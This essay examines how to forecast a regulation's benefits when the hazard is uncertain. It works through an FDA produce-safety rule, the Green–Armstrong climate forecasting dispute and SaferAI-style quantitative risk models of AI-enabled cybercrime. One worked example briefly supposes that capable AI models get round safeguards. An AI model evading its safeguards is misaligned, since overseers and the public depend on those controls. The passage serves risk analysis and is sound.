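# Forecasting the impact of regulation when the underlying hazard is uncertain

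## The parts of a forecast of what a regulation will do

A regulatory impact forecast is an estimate of how the world will differ if a government adopts a rule. Agencies make them for rules on things such as food, water and chemicals, mostly to see whether a rule's benefits will exceed its costs. Some forecasts draw on decades of records. Others concern dangers that have never materialised, so experts disagree about how likely the harm is. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, poses dangers of this kind.

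A forecast of what a rule will do has four parts, which follow a list that Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Global warming*, drew up for climate policy:

- The hazard is the event or condition that could cause harm, with a measure and a period attached. An example is the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.
- The effects are the harm that follows if the hazard occurs, in deaths, money or some other unit.
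- The policy effect is the share by which a policy, if everyone carries it out fully, reduces the expected harm.
- Implementation is the share of that intended effect that the policy achieves after enactment.

Forecasters measure a policy against a baseline, which is what would happen without the policy, including whatever companies would do voluntarily. British guidance on flood defences, *10. Identify, quantify and value impacts*, defines the benefit of a scheme as the flood damage under the baseline, typically doing nothing, minus the damage with the scheme in place.

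Decomposition means splitting a forecast into parts, estimating each part separately and combining the estimates. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes a general version, in which analysts break a broad issue into the drivers that influence it, find measurable signals for each driver, collect forecasts of those signals and combine the results.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that international safety standards use "hazard" more narrowly, to mean a source of potential harm, such as high voltage or a pathogen, and treat the event that releases the harm separately. The broader meaning also includes the event, because a forecaster needs something to count.

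### A food-safety rule

In 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set safety standards for farms that grow fruit and vegetables. The FDA's economic analysis for the rule, *Standards for the Growing, Harvesting, Packing and Holding of Produce*, contains a figure for each of the four parts of a forecast.

The hazard was illness from contaminated produce. FDA's outbreak records for 2003 to 2012 listed 7,050 cases, or about 705 a year, but most food poisoning never reaches such records. The agency's economists calculated the share of each germ's recorded cases that came from produce and applied it to a published estimate of all the illness the germ causes. For salmonella, 11% of about 1.07 million yearly illnesses gave 119,226. The economists then subtracted 5.8% for produce the rule didn't cover and added four illnesses with no identified germ for every one with a known cause. The result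 was 916,432 preventable illnesses a year, about 1,300 times the yearly number in the outbreak records, so most of the hazard figure came from inference even though the danger was familiar.

To value the effects, the economists put a price on each illness, including what people would pay to avoid pain and early death. They priced a listeria case at about $1.57 million and a case with no identified germ at $409. The total was roughly $2.5 billion a year. Such prices are open to dispute. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argued in *Benefits of Food Safety Rules Much Greater than Even the FDA Suggests* that the $1.04 billion in yearly benefits claimed for an earlier draft of the rule was far too low.

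FDA based its estimate of the policy effect partly on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements from experts when measurements are scarce. It divided contamination into eight routes and estimated each route's share of the total and how much of that share the rule would remove. For example, it estimated that water used in growing and harvesting accounted for about 16% of contamination and that the rule would remove about 54% of that, cutting the total by 9%. Across all eight routes, the estimated reduction was about 56%, worth $1.39 billion a year.

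That figure applies only once the rule is in full operation. Farms had at least two years to comply, small farms had longer, and some water requirements came later still, so the forecast showed no benefit in the first year, $826 million in the third and the full amount only from the seventh. Spread over ten years at a 7% discount rate, the benefit was $925 million a year, two thirds of the full amount, and the timetable accounts for the whole reduction. FDA (2019) later postponed compliance dates and estimated that the delay would cut benefits by $96 million a year while saving $10 million in costs.

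FDA estimated that the original rule would cost US farms $366 million a year, leaving a net benefit of $559 million. (It would cost foreign farms about another $138 million.) FDA's lowest estimate of the benefit still exceeded its highest estimate of the cost by $309 million, so uncertainty within those ranges did not affect the decision.

The baseline drew more criticism. FDA relied on a farm census and several surveys, one of them from 1999, to find out what farmers already did. A comment on the proposed rule from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, objected that FDA had made too little effort to establish current practice or to connect it with public health. The choice of baseline can also change what a rule appears to do. When FDA later replaced the 2015 testing requirements for water used before harvest, its economists compared the new rule with those requirements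 and with a second baseline, which FDA had described at the proposal stage as a world with no such water provisions.

### The same parts for frontier AI

One much-discussed danger of AI models is that they could help someone cause an epidemic. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that large language models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

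That is a hazard forecast, with a measure and a period. It sets a minimum of 100,000 deaths but doesn't estimate how many more there might be. Participants in the same study also gave forecasts for 2028 under various mitigation scenarios, which bear on the policy effect, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. A forecast that assumes a safeguard is in place does not estimate its implementation.

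Such answers are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome given that something else happens, whether or not it causes the outcome. A regulator wants a causal forecast, which gives the probability of the outcome if the government imposed a policy, regardless of the conditions that would normally lead to that policy. The two would differ if, for example, governments adopted strict safeguards mainly after the danger had grown, because the safeguards would then be associated with high risk even if they reduced it.

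Some of the generalists in this research are superforecasters, people who have no special knowledge of the subject but have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, which is one reason to ask them as well as specialists. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted the result of a laboratory trial more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology did. The trial measured uplift, the improvement in a person's performance at a task from access to an AI system. Uplift contributes to the hazard, but the two need not grow in proportion. The forecasters thought that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial would go with a doubling of the chance of an outbreak.

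Analysts get from uplift to harm by building a risk model, a chain of steps from a hazard to a harm with a number or range for each step. Ziosi and colleagues sketch one for cybercrime. In it, attackers use AI to collect the email addresses of small firms, write malicious software and compose convincing messages, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often. An analyst would need to estimate both increases and the money that firms lose.

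The evidence is thin for the later parts of the forecast too. Ziosi and colleagues call the evidence on how well AI safeguards work severely limited, since many safeguards are recent and some have no record of real-world use. They also find that AI developers choose different baselines, such as human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. If each new model is allowed to be slightly riskier than the last, total risk can rise substantially even though each comparison shows only a small increase.

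### The formula and an example rule

The four parts combine by multiplication:

expected net benefit = hazard probability × loss × policy effect × implementation − cost

Here, "expected" means the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In an example from *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), a 30% chance of a harm of 1,000 and a 70% chance of no harm give an expected harm of 300.

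Suppose a rule for frontier AI developers is proposed, with invented figures. The average estimate of the hazard is a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. If developers fully implemented the rule, it would cut that loss by 30%, or $300 million a year. At 60% implementation, the expected benefit is $180 million. The rule costs $150 million a year, so the expected net benefit is $30 million a year.

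The benefit only narrowly exceeds the cost. The two would be equal if implementation were 50% instead of 60%, or if the policy effect were 25% instead of 30%. Because the parts are multiplied together, a given percentage error in any one of them changes the benefit by the same percentage.

The largest errors are likely to be in the hazard estimate. The 1% could, for example, average over two possibilities. There might be a 20% chance that the true hazard is 4.2% a year and an 80% chance that it is 0.2%.

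| | Chance that this is the true world | Yearly hazard | Expected benefit | Net benefit after the $150 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-hazard world | 20% | 4.2% | $756 million | $606 million |
| Low-hazard world | 80% | 0.2% | $36 million | −$114 million |
| Average | | 1% | $180 million | $30 million |

The net benefit is not close to $30 million in either world. The rule will probably lose money, and it passes the test only because its net benefit would be so large in the less likely world. Only the hazard differs between the two worlds, so whether the rule's benefits exceed its costs depends on the hazard.

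The formula is also valid only if the parts do not vary together. Suppose the policy effect is 10% in the high-hazard world and 35% in the other, because the models that create the high hazard are also good at getting round safeguards. The average effect is still 30% and every other average is unchanged, but the expected benefit falls from $180 million to $84 million and the rule no longer covers its cost. A forecaster who estimates each part separately and multiplies the averages would miss this.

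Some people object to averaging at all. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* points out that averaging can make an extreme harm look like a minimal risk if its probability is very low. One alternative in that paper is to assess severity first and estimate probabilities only for AI systems that could do grave harm. A single figure for the loss is also a simplification. Under the British guidance on flood defences, analysts assess a range of floods, from minor to severe, and combine the damage into an annual average. Analysts could do the same for AI catastrophes if they had a probability for each size.

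### Known odds and unknown odds

The 1% combines two kinds of uncertainty. The simpler kind is like that of a roulette wheel, where nobody can predict the next spin, but the odds are known and watching more spins does not change them. Within either world of the example, the catastrophe is random in the same way. With a hazard of 4.2% a year, about 96 years in 100 pass without a catastrophe, and chance determines which years have one.

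The 20% chance of being in the high-hazard world is different because it expresses ignorance of a hazard that already has some true value. Evidence can reduce that ignorance, but experience does so slowly when events are rare. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is about 98% in the low-hazard world and 65% in the high-hazard one, so someone who began with the 20% estimate should lower it only to about 14% after ten such years. By contrast, there are hundreds of thousands of produce illnesses a year, so luck largely averages out and a regulator can learn from the count.

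Even this example understates the difficulty, because it assumes that the analyst knows which worlds are possible and how much a catastrophe would cost. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that many potential harms from frontier AI have neither happened nor been seriously imagined, so no one can list all the relevant events, let alone assign them probabilities. The paper proposes inventing adverse scenarios in a structured way before trying to quantify them.

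What should a government do when the hazard is this uncertain? Five answers have defenders:

- A government should regulate only when it has a valid forecast of every part, from the hazard to implementation.
- Risk models and expert judgement can supply a usable estimate of every part, even where records are sparse.
- Probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable for governments to base policy on them.
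- An uncertain hazard is itself a reason to regulate early, before anyone has measured it.
- A government can choose rules without settling the hazard's probability, for instance by finding the break-even probability, at which a policy's expected benefit equals its cost, or by adopting a trigger rule, whose duties begin only when a stated measurement or forecast crosses a threshold.

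## The view that every part must be validly forecast before regulating

J. Scott Armstrong, a researcher on forecasting methods at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, developed the strictest of the five answers over more than a decade, mostly with his colleague Kesten Green. They used it mainly to criticize climate policy, which is also where it is easiest to test, because temperature records go back to 1850.

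### From two kinds of forecast to a rule for governments

Armstrong (1999), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, distinguished forecasts without an intervention, which show where present trends lead and whom they affect, from forecasts with one. Both need to cover the whole system, and he warned that a forecast covering only part of it might be worse than none. In the early 1990s, Santiago, Chile, let cars into its centre on alternate days, depending on whether their number plates were odd or even. A forecast of the effect on pollution would have to allow for drivers who bought an old second car with the other kind of plate. Armstrong also described how McDonald's gave up plastic packaging under public pressure over waste, although some analysts concluded that paper caused more pollution once they counted its production.

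Green and Armstrong applied this scheme to climate in 2007. Their working paper lists the four parts already described, with global temperature as the hazard and successful implementation as the last part. The published version lists only three, replacing the separate forecast of implementation with the costs and benefits of policies "that could be successfully implemented". This leaves out the chance that such a policy may still take effect late or only in part. In the FDA's produce rule, the compliance timetable alone cut the yearly benefit by a third.

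Green and Armstrong argue that a climate policy helps only if the planet warms substantially, the warming does serious net harm and the policy prevents enough of that harm to justify its cost. Without a valid forecast of the warming, nobody knows how much harm there is to prevent, so even a careful study of a carbon tax cannot establish the tax's benefits. They concluded that a failure to forecast any one of the three validly would make the other forecasts "meaningless". In their view, a government should act only if valid and reliable forecasts show that a policy has net benefits. In *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, their testimony to a committee of the US Congress, Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011) compared the case for regulation to a three-legged stool and put the burden of proof on the government.

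A forecast with one wholly unknown part is not necessarily meaningless, even though the parts multiply together and the product is therefore unknown. If a valid forecast showed that a policy would barely reduce emissions, a government could reject the policy without knowing anything about future temperatures.

The argument also depends on what counts as a valid forecast. Green and Armstrong require a method that has proved accurate on problems of the same type. Unaided expert judgement fails this test, however much the experts know. Their main evidence was a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected over 82,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. The experts did little or no better than non-experts, and neither group did well against simple rules. Green and Armstrong allowed an exception for experts who get prompt, clear feedback, such as meteorologists forecasting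 up to five days ahead. They did not extend it to climate models, which they called "mathematical ways for the experts to express their opinions", because scientists have to use judgement to set many of the values in them.

The word "unaided" leaves room for expert opinion gathered by structured methods. In 1999 Armstrong recommended structured ways of questioning experts, one of which he thought useful even where data were poor. The 2011 testimony took a harder line, dismissing expert opinion on complex problems such as climate change as useless.

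### The audit and the no-change benchmark

Green and Armstrong examined whether climate forecasts met their standard, using the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Each spent about an hour rating the report's chapter on climate models against a checklist of 140 forecasting principles. They judged 127 principles relevant and found enough information to rate 89. In their view, the IPCC's procedures violated 72 of the 89, 60 of them clearly. One violation they considered critical was that the chapter gave no evidence of how accurately the models made long-term forecasts on data not used to build them. None of the chapter's 788 references appeared to concern forecasting methods.

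The complaint about testing was reasonable. Keenlyside (2011), commenting on later work in this dispute, agreed that researchers had traditionally judged climate models by how well they reproduced the climate rather than how well they predicted it. The count of 72 is weaker evidence. Both auditors had helped develop the audit software, and nobody had taken up their invitation to repeat the audit by the time they published. By their own account, only 31 of the 140 principles have strong empirical support. Because the checklist rates procedures, a forecast could also score badly on it and still be accurate.

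In *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making*, Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009) tested the accuracy of a benchmark forecast of no change, in which the global temperature in every future year equals this year's. They applied it to the British Met Office's temperature record, starting from each year since 1850 and forecasting up to 100 years ahead. The 10,750 resulting forecasts had an average error of 0.18 °C at 20 years and 0.24 °C at 50 years. They argued that these errors were so small that even a perfect forecast would be unlikely to help policymakers.

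They then tested the IPCC's 1992 projection of 0.03 °C of warming a year by dividing its total error by that of the no-change forecast. A ratio below 1 means the IPCC's projection had the smaller error.

| Years forecast | Temperature record | Forecasts start from | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2008 | Surface thermometers | 1991 only | 0.98 |
| 1992–2008 | Satellites | 1991 only | 1.82 |
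| 1992–2008 | Surface thermometers | Each year in turn | 0.84 |
| 1992–2008 | Satellites | Each year in turn | 0.95 |
| 1851–1975 | Surface thermometers | 1850 only | 10.1 |
| 1851–1975 | Surface thermometers | Each year in turn | 7.67 |
| 1851–1975, 91 to 100 years ahead | Surface thermometers | Each year in turn | 12.6 |

For the years that the IPCC was actually forecasting, its projection did slightly better than a forecast of no change in three of the four tests. All the very large ratios come from 1851–1975, and the test's design made them almost inevitable. At 0.03 °C a year, the world would have warmed by 3.75 °C between 1850 and 1975, far more than it did. But the IPCC made its projection for a period when greenhouse gases were rising quickly. Atmospheric carbon dioxide rose by only about 16% in those 125 years, then by nearly 30% in the next 50. Green and colleagues defended the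 test by imagining scientists in 1850 who had noticed that greenhouse gases were growing exponentially. Such slow growth would have given those scientists no reason to expect modern rates of warming.

### How the temperature forecasts turned out

The 2009 paper ended with a forecast that every remaining year of the century would be within 0.5 °C of 2008. In NASA's record of surface temperatures, this held through 2022, but 2023, 2024 and 2025 were all more than 0.5 °C warmer than 2008, and 2024 was about 0.7 °C warmer. Comparing 2024 with 2008 exaggerates the error a little, since 2008 was fairly cool for its decade and 2024 was exceptionally hot. Still, the IPCC warming rate that Green and colleagues had criticised would have put 2024 at 0.48 °C above 2008, which is too low but much closer than a forecast of no change.

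Fildes and Kourentzes (2011), in *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change*, had already compared the no-change forecast with a wider set of methods, including ones that extend recent trends, neural networks, and a Met Office climate model that started each forecast from the observed state of the air and oceans. They measured the average error in °C.

| Method | 10 years ahead, 1992–2007 | 20 years ahead, 1978–2007 | 20 years ahead, 1958–2007 |
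|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.202 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| Extended recent trend (Holt's method) | 0.088 | 0.306 | 0.355 |
| Neural network using carbon dioxide emissions | 0.088 | 0.131 | 0.195 |
| Met Office climate model | 0.127 | – | – |

The no-change forecast did badly in recent decades but was competitive over the longer period, when temperatures were flat for part of the time. The ten-year comparison with the climate model uses only 16 forecasts, but the pattern still suggests why a good average record since 1850 was a poor guide to the next few decades. A no-change forecast works well until something starts to push the temperature steadily in one direction, and it gives no information about when that will happen.

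Fildes and Kourentzes argued that greenhouse gases will rise to levels outside the range of the modern record, so a model's past accuracy can't be enough to show that it will work in future, and modellers also need to check its physics. But Fildes and Kourentzes agreed with Green and Armstrong that governments should hesitate to act on models that have never been shown to forecast accurately. They also found that climate models did poorly at local forecasts, with ten-year errors across six places that were 2.7 times those of a no-change forecast. This matters for the next part of the forecast because people suffer the effects of the weather where they live.

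In reply, Green, Soon and Armstrong (2013), in *Evidence-Based Forecasting for Climate Change*, calculated that across 1,190 forecasts, a no-change forecast had errors 2% smaller than the average for six alternatives. That comparison left out the climate model and averaged good alternatives with bad ones. They also acknowledged that a combination of the forecasts had errors 8% smaller than the no-change forecast.

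Stronger evidence on climate models came later, when enough time had passed to check their projections. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed, and found that ten were consistent with it. A projection can be wrong because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or because its author misjudged future emissions, so the researchers also compared how much warming each model produced for a given change in greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. By that measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

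This is close to the test that Green and Armstrong wanted, because the forecasts were published before the outcome was known. The second measure is more useful to a regulator, who needs to know how temperatures would change if a policy changed emissions. But the evidence took decades to accumulate, and a government that insisted on it before acting would have had no climate policy during that time.

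### The proposed bet with Al Gore

In 2007 Armstrong challenged Al Gore, the former US vice president, to a ten-year bet. Each would put up $10,000 for charity. Armstrong would forecast no change, and Gore could choose a forecast from any climate model. According to HuffPost's *Betting on Climate*, the original terms called for forecasts of annual temperatures at ten weather stations. Armstrong told Econlib (2007) that he could win even if the world warmed, because the bet was about the size of the errors rather than the direction of change.

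Gore declined, but Armstrong scored an imaginary version of the bet using monthly satellite measurements of global temperature. He wrote in Wharton Magazine that he had assigned Gore a warming rate of 3 °C a century, which he described as the IPCC's commonly adopted forecast.

Critics objected to that rate. Moyhu (2018), a blog, pointed out that the IPCC's 2007 report had projected about 0.2 °C a decade at the surface, whereas the satellites measured the air above it. On RealClimate, a site run by climate scientists, Gavin (2021), in *Don't climate bet against the house*, accused Armstrong of making up the higher figure. That goes too far, since the IPCC did project 0.3 °C a decade in 1990 and 1992, but the figure was out of date by the time of the challenge. Using it helped Armstrong, because a forecast of no change beats a forecast of 0.3 °C a decade whenever the actual rate is below 0.15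 °C, but beats 0.2 °C only when the actual rate is below 0.1 °C.

The scoring also helped Armstrong because it added up the errors for every month from the start, when the two forecasts were almost the same. After five years they were still only 0.15 °C apart, so natural swings in temperature could easily decide which was closer. By then the no-change forecast had been closer in 40 of the 60 months, and its total error was 14% smaller. Armstrong declared a moral victory at the end of the decade, although Fox News' *Al Gore would have lost global warming bet, academic says* noted that the warming forecast had been more accurate in the last two years.

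By the end of 2020, according to Gavin, the satellite record showed warming of more than 0.3 °C a decade since 2007, faster than the rate Armstrong had assigned to Gore. Yet the no-change forecast was still narrowly ahead on Armstrong's monthly score, though it had fallen behind on the equivalent annual score. A test that can favour a no-change forecast during such warming is little help in deciding whether a government should prepare for warming. Armstrong had estimated his chance of winning at only about 70% and thought that policy required much longer tests.

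### Economic damage

Temperature forecasts have succeeded, but the harm from warming has to be forecast separately. Economists estimate it with integrated assessment models, which combine a simple climate model with a model of the economy. The US government has used these models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from one extra ton of carbon dioxide. Each model requires a damage function, an equation that converts degrees of warming into lost income.

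In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called these models "close to useless" for policy analysis. He objected mainly that neither theory nor data supported the damage functions, especially for large amounts of warming. Suppose 2 °C of warming costs 1% of income. If damage rises with the square of temperature, 4 °C costs 4%. If it rises with the cube, 4 °C costs 8%. No modern economy has experienced 4 °C of global warming, so no one can check which curve is right. Pindyck also objected that the modellers' choice of discount rate, which sets how much future harm counts today, was arbitrary but had a huge effect on the results.

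John Weyant, who works on such models at Stanford University, argued in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (2017) that they help people understand how the parts of the problem interact and compare policies, despite the great uncertainty in their results. This is a reasonable defence of using the models to organise an argument, but it doesn't make their damage estimates valid forecasts in Green and Armstrong's sense. Official estimates have also remained unstable. The US government's central figure for the social cost of carbon was $51 a ton in 2021. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency put it at $190, partly because it used a lower discount rate.

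Under the strict view, this dispute alone would rule out any climate policy that depends on an estimate of the damage, however accurate the temperature forecasts became. Despite his own criticism of the models, Pindyck thought governments should still act, as insurance against a catastrophe, and that rough judgements about its probability and cost would guide them better than the models. The economist Martin Weitzman had also centred his case for climate policy on extreme outcomes. So a person can accept much of Green and Armstrong's criticism of forecasts and still reject their rule against regulating without valid ones.

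### Whether doing nothing needs a forecast

That rule assumes that having no policy is a safe default. Green and colleagues suggested in 2009 that policy forecasts should use inaction as the benchmark, "as that is typically the least costly". But whether inaction is the least costly option depends on how large the hazard is and how much harm it does, which they said nobody could forecast. Armstrong was more even-handed in his 1999 chapter, where he wrote that people who choose not to act must consider whether current trends will be favourable or unfavourable.

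Armstrong and colleagues offered some evidence that intervention tends to go wrong. They listed 26 earlier alarms they considered similar to the one over global warming, and two of them rated the outcomes. Their preliminary ratings were that none of the alarming forecasts was correct, and that governments intervened in 23 cases, never effectively, and did harm in 20. However, the list includes the alarms over lead in petrol, asbestos, and chemicals called CFCs. Asbestos does cause lung disease, and CFCs did damage the ozone layer. Ratings that count these as false alarms are not a sound basis for predicting what a new regulation will do.

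A better defence of inaction is that a policy's costs are usually easier to predict than its benefits. Green and Armstrong claimed that a forecast of warming had no more credence than a forecast of cooling. If the two really were equally likely and equally harmful, a policy designed to limit warming would have a definite cost and no clear benefit. But by their own standard, Green and Armstrong would have to validate the claim that warming and cooling are equally likely and equally harmful. The defence is also harder to apply to catastrophes such as an epidemic or an AI disaster, because there is no equally likely opposite event to offset the risk.

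In the previous section's example, the estimated hazard was 1% a year, and the AI rule would cover its cost at anything above roughly 0.8% if the other figures were unchanged. An official who rejects the rule because nobody can validate the 1% estimate is acting as if the true figure were below 0.8%, which nobody has validated either. There may be good reasons to put the burden of proof on regulators, such as the difficulty of repealing a bad rule. But these are reasons to prefer one kind of mistake to another, and research on forecasting accuracy can't establish them.

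Green and Armstrong were less strict than their rule suggests. Near the end of the 2007 paper, they noted that some policies may be worthwhile whatever the climate does, and they recommended forecasting costs and benefits under a range of possible climates. If a policy did well across the whole range, a government could justify it without a valid temperature forecast, and the forecasts of its effects would not be meaningless.

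Without that concession, the rule would be even harder to satisfy for frontier AI than for climate. Climate scientists could compare each year's temperature with earlier forecasts. Nobody can build a similar record for a type of catastrophe that has never happened, so a government that waited for such a record could not regulate until the catastrophes had begun.

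## The view that every part can be estimated with risk models and expert judgement

An official who approves or rejects a rule makes assumptions about the hazard, the harm and the effect of the policy, even if unstated. People who build risk models want decision-makers to write these assumptions down as figures, with ranges, so that others can find the mistakes.

AI companies also act on estimates that they haven't stated. Their safety frameworks mostly set capability thresholds, which require added safeguards once a model does well enough on tests of a dangerous skill. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a model's abilities are only the source of a risk, and that the size of the risk also depends on who would misuse the model and against whom. A company that follows such a framework has in effect judged that the risk is tolerable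 below the threshold and that the safeguards are good enough above it, without putting a number on either. By contrast, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets a numerical limit, requiring that failures which would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

Numbers also make a forecast easier to refute. Almost any later figures will fit a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase the damage from cybercrime, but if analysts predict a tenfold increase and the recorded damage stays flat, they know something in their model is wrong.

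### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear regulators originally relied on engineering rules, such as requirements for backup systems, rather than on estimates of how likely an accident was. That began to change in 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. There had been too few serious accidents at power reactors to calculate a rate directly, so Rasmussen's team estimated one from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. They used event trees, which start with something going wrong and follow each way it could develop, and fault trees, which start with an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could produce it.

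In 1978 a review group told the commission that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Rasmussen's team had ranked accidents that began with small leaks as more dangerous than the large pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on, and interest in their method revived. In 1995 the commission adopted a policy of using risk models more widely in its decisions.

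Rasmussen's study helped to find a neglected danger, even though its figures looked more precise than they were. Analysts of AI misuse have a harder job than he did. He could use failure records for pumps, and pumps don't change their behaviour to get round a safety system as criminals do.

### From an AI model to a harm in six steps

Murray and colleagues, mostly from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, adapted these techniques to AI. They have tested their method in depth only on cybercrime. They think it would also suit biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems, but they do not claim this for diffuse harms such as job losses.

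An analyst first chooses which scenarios to model, describing each by its attacker, target and type of attack. For cybercrime, Murray and colleagues listed options that give 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they kept those that were realistic, common in the past and likely to be affected by AI. This favours familiar attacks, which they consider acceptable in a forecast for the next 12 months because new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the total.

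The second step is to split each scenario into parts that an expert can estimate:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The first three parts give the hazard, measured as the number of successful attacks a year, and the last gives the effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected harm is $50 million a year. If AI increases the chance of success to 3% and each of the other parts by a fifth, the harm rises to about $130 million, 2.6 times as much, although no part has doubled.

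Analysts usually split the chance of success further, into the stages that an attacker has to complete. Finer splitting makes each question easier to answer and shows where a defence would do the most good, but it can make the answers worse. An expert who judges whether a state's hackers could get into a network can draw on everything they know about past break-ins. If the same expert has to judge five smaller stages, they must imagine a particular route. A colleague may imagine a different one, and the product of their answers may then describe an attack that neither had in mind. Murray and colleagues stop splitting once an expert can estimate a stage directly. They also leave a stage whole if records show how often attackers complete it but not how they do so.

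Next, the analyst uses incident records and case studies to estimate every part as if attackers had no useful help from AI. Murray and colleagues call this the baseline risk, although the baseline for judging a policy would include any AI that attackers could use without the policy. An outside expert then reviews the figures. To test the review, the researchers gave one expert twelve probabilities after altering three of them, along with the reasoning behind them, and he objected to all three. This is mild evidence that reviewers can spot a bad figure, but it doesn't show that the other nine were right.

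The fourth step is to find a measurement of AI models that is relevant to each part. Murray and colleagues think the most comprehensive evidence comes from trials of people working with and without AI, and from experts' attempts to provoke harmful behaviour from models. But such studies are expensive and go out of date with each new model, so the researchers used benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI. They looked for benchmarks that the best models were still far from completing, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them.

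Experts then estimate how benchmark results relate to each part of the risk model. The researchers ask them to suppose that a certain task is the hardest that an AI model can solve more than 90% of the time. The experts then estimate, for instance, how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to complete a given stage. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve relating test results to risk, including for models that nobody has built yet. For each answer, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. They answer alone, discuss the results as a group and then answer again. For one risk model, this can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the type of crime.

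In the last step, a computer combines the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. It picks an expert at random, draws one value for each part from that expert's ranges, calculates the harm and repeats the process many times. An analyst can then state the probability that the average yearly harm exceeds, say, $1 billion. The spread of results reflects uncertainty about that average but leaves out random variation from year to year, so it doesn't show how much worse than average a single bad year could be.

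### Nine models of cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of hacking competition puzzles, and BountyBench of real software flaws.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These nine covered only one scenario, in which criminals attack small firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. That scenario alone required each expert to make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. For the other scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented experts. One human expert then checked all of its answers for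 implausible values.

They compared the world without AI with two levels of AI ability. The lower level matched the best published results as of October 2025, when a leading model completed 55% of Cybench and another completed 12.5% of BountyBench. The higher level was a hypothetical model that could complete every task in both benchmarks. In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the lower level increased the expected harm, most of all for fraudulent emails from amateurs. The totals were much larger at the higher level. The increases followed no consistent pattern across more and less skilled attackers, and none of the four parts accounted for most of the increase in every scenario.

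In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, AI appeared to reduce the harm. The language model had sometimes reasoned that current AI would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but the researchers also traced the fall to the shape of its ranges. For quantities such as damage, they calculated an average from each range:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

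Suppose the most likely loss without AI is $10 million, with a range from $5 million to $100 million. The average is about $24 million because the top of the range is so high. If an estimator decides that AI raises the most likely loss to $11 million but gives a range of only $8 million to $15 million, the average with AI is about $11 million. The modelled harm therefore falls by more than half, even though the estimator thinks AI makes attacks slightly more damaging.

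The researchers could find this error only because every range and reason was on record, which supports the argument for explicit estimates. The error also shows that the totals can change direction because of how an estimator handles uncertainty.

The human experts and the language model both estimated the ransomware scenario, and comparing their answers gives some idea of how far the totals can be trusted. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were much larger, in some comparisons by more than a factor of ten. A minority of very high simulated values also raised the average of the experts' results above the middle half of those values.

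There is also no strong reason to treat the human answers as correct. Experts who were far from the group's average should have given wider ranges if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert's figure for a world with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting value. The experts disagreed most about quantities, and their disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which is where a regulator would most want guidance.

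Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism. That seems right, because an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten is little help with a decision as close as the one on the example rule for AI developers. It could still be enough for an easier decision, such as whether to adopt a rule whose benefits appear to be fifty times its costs.

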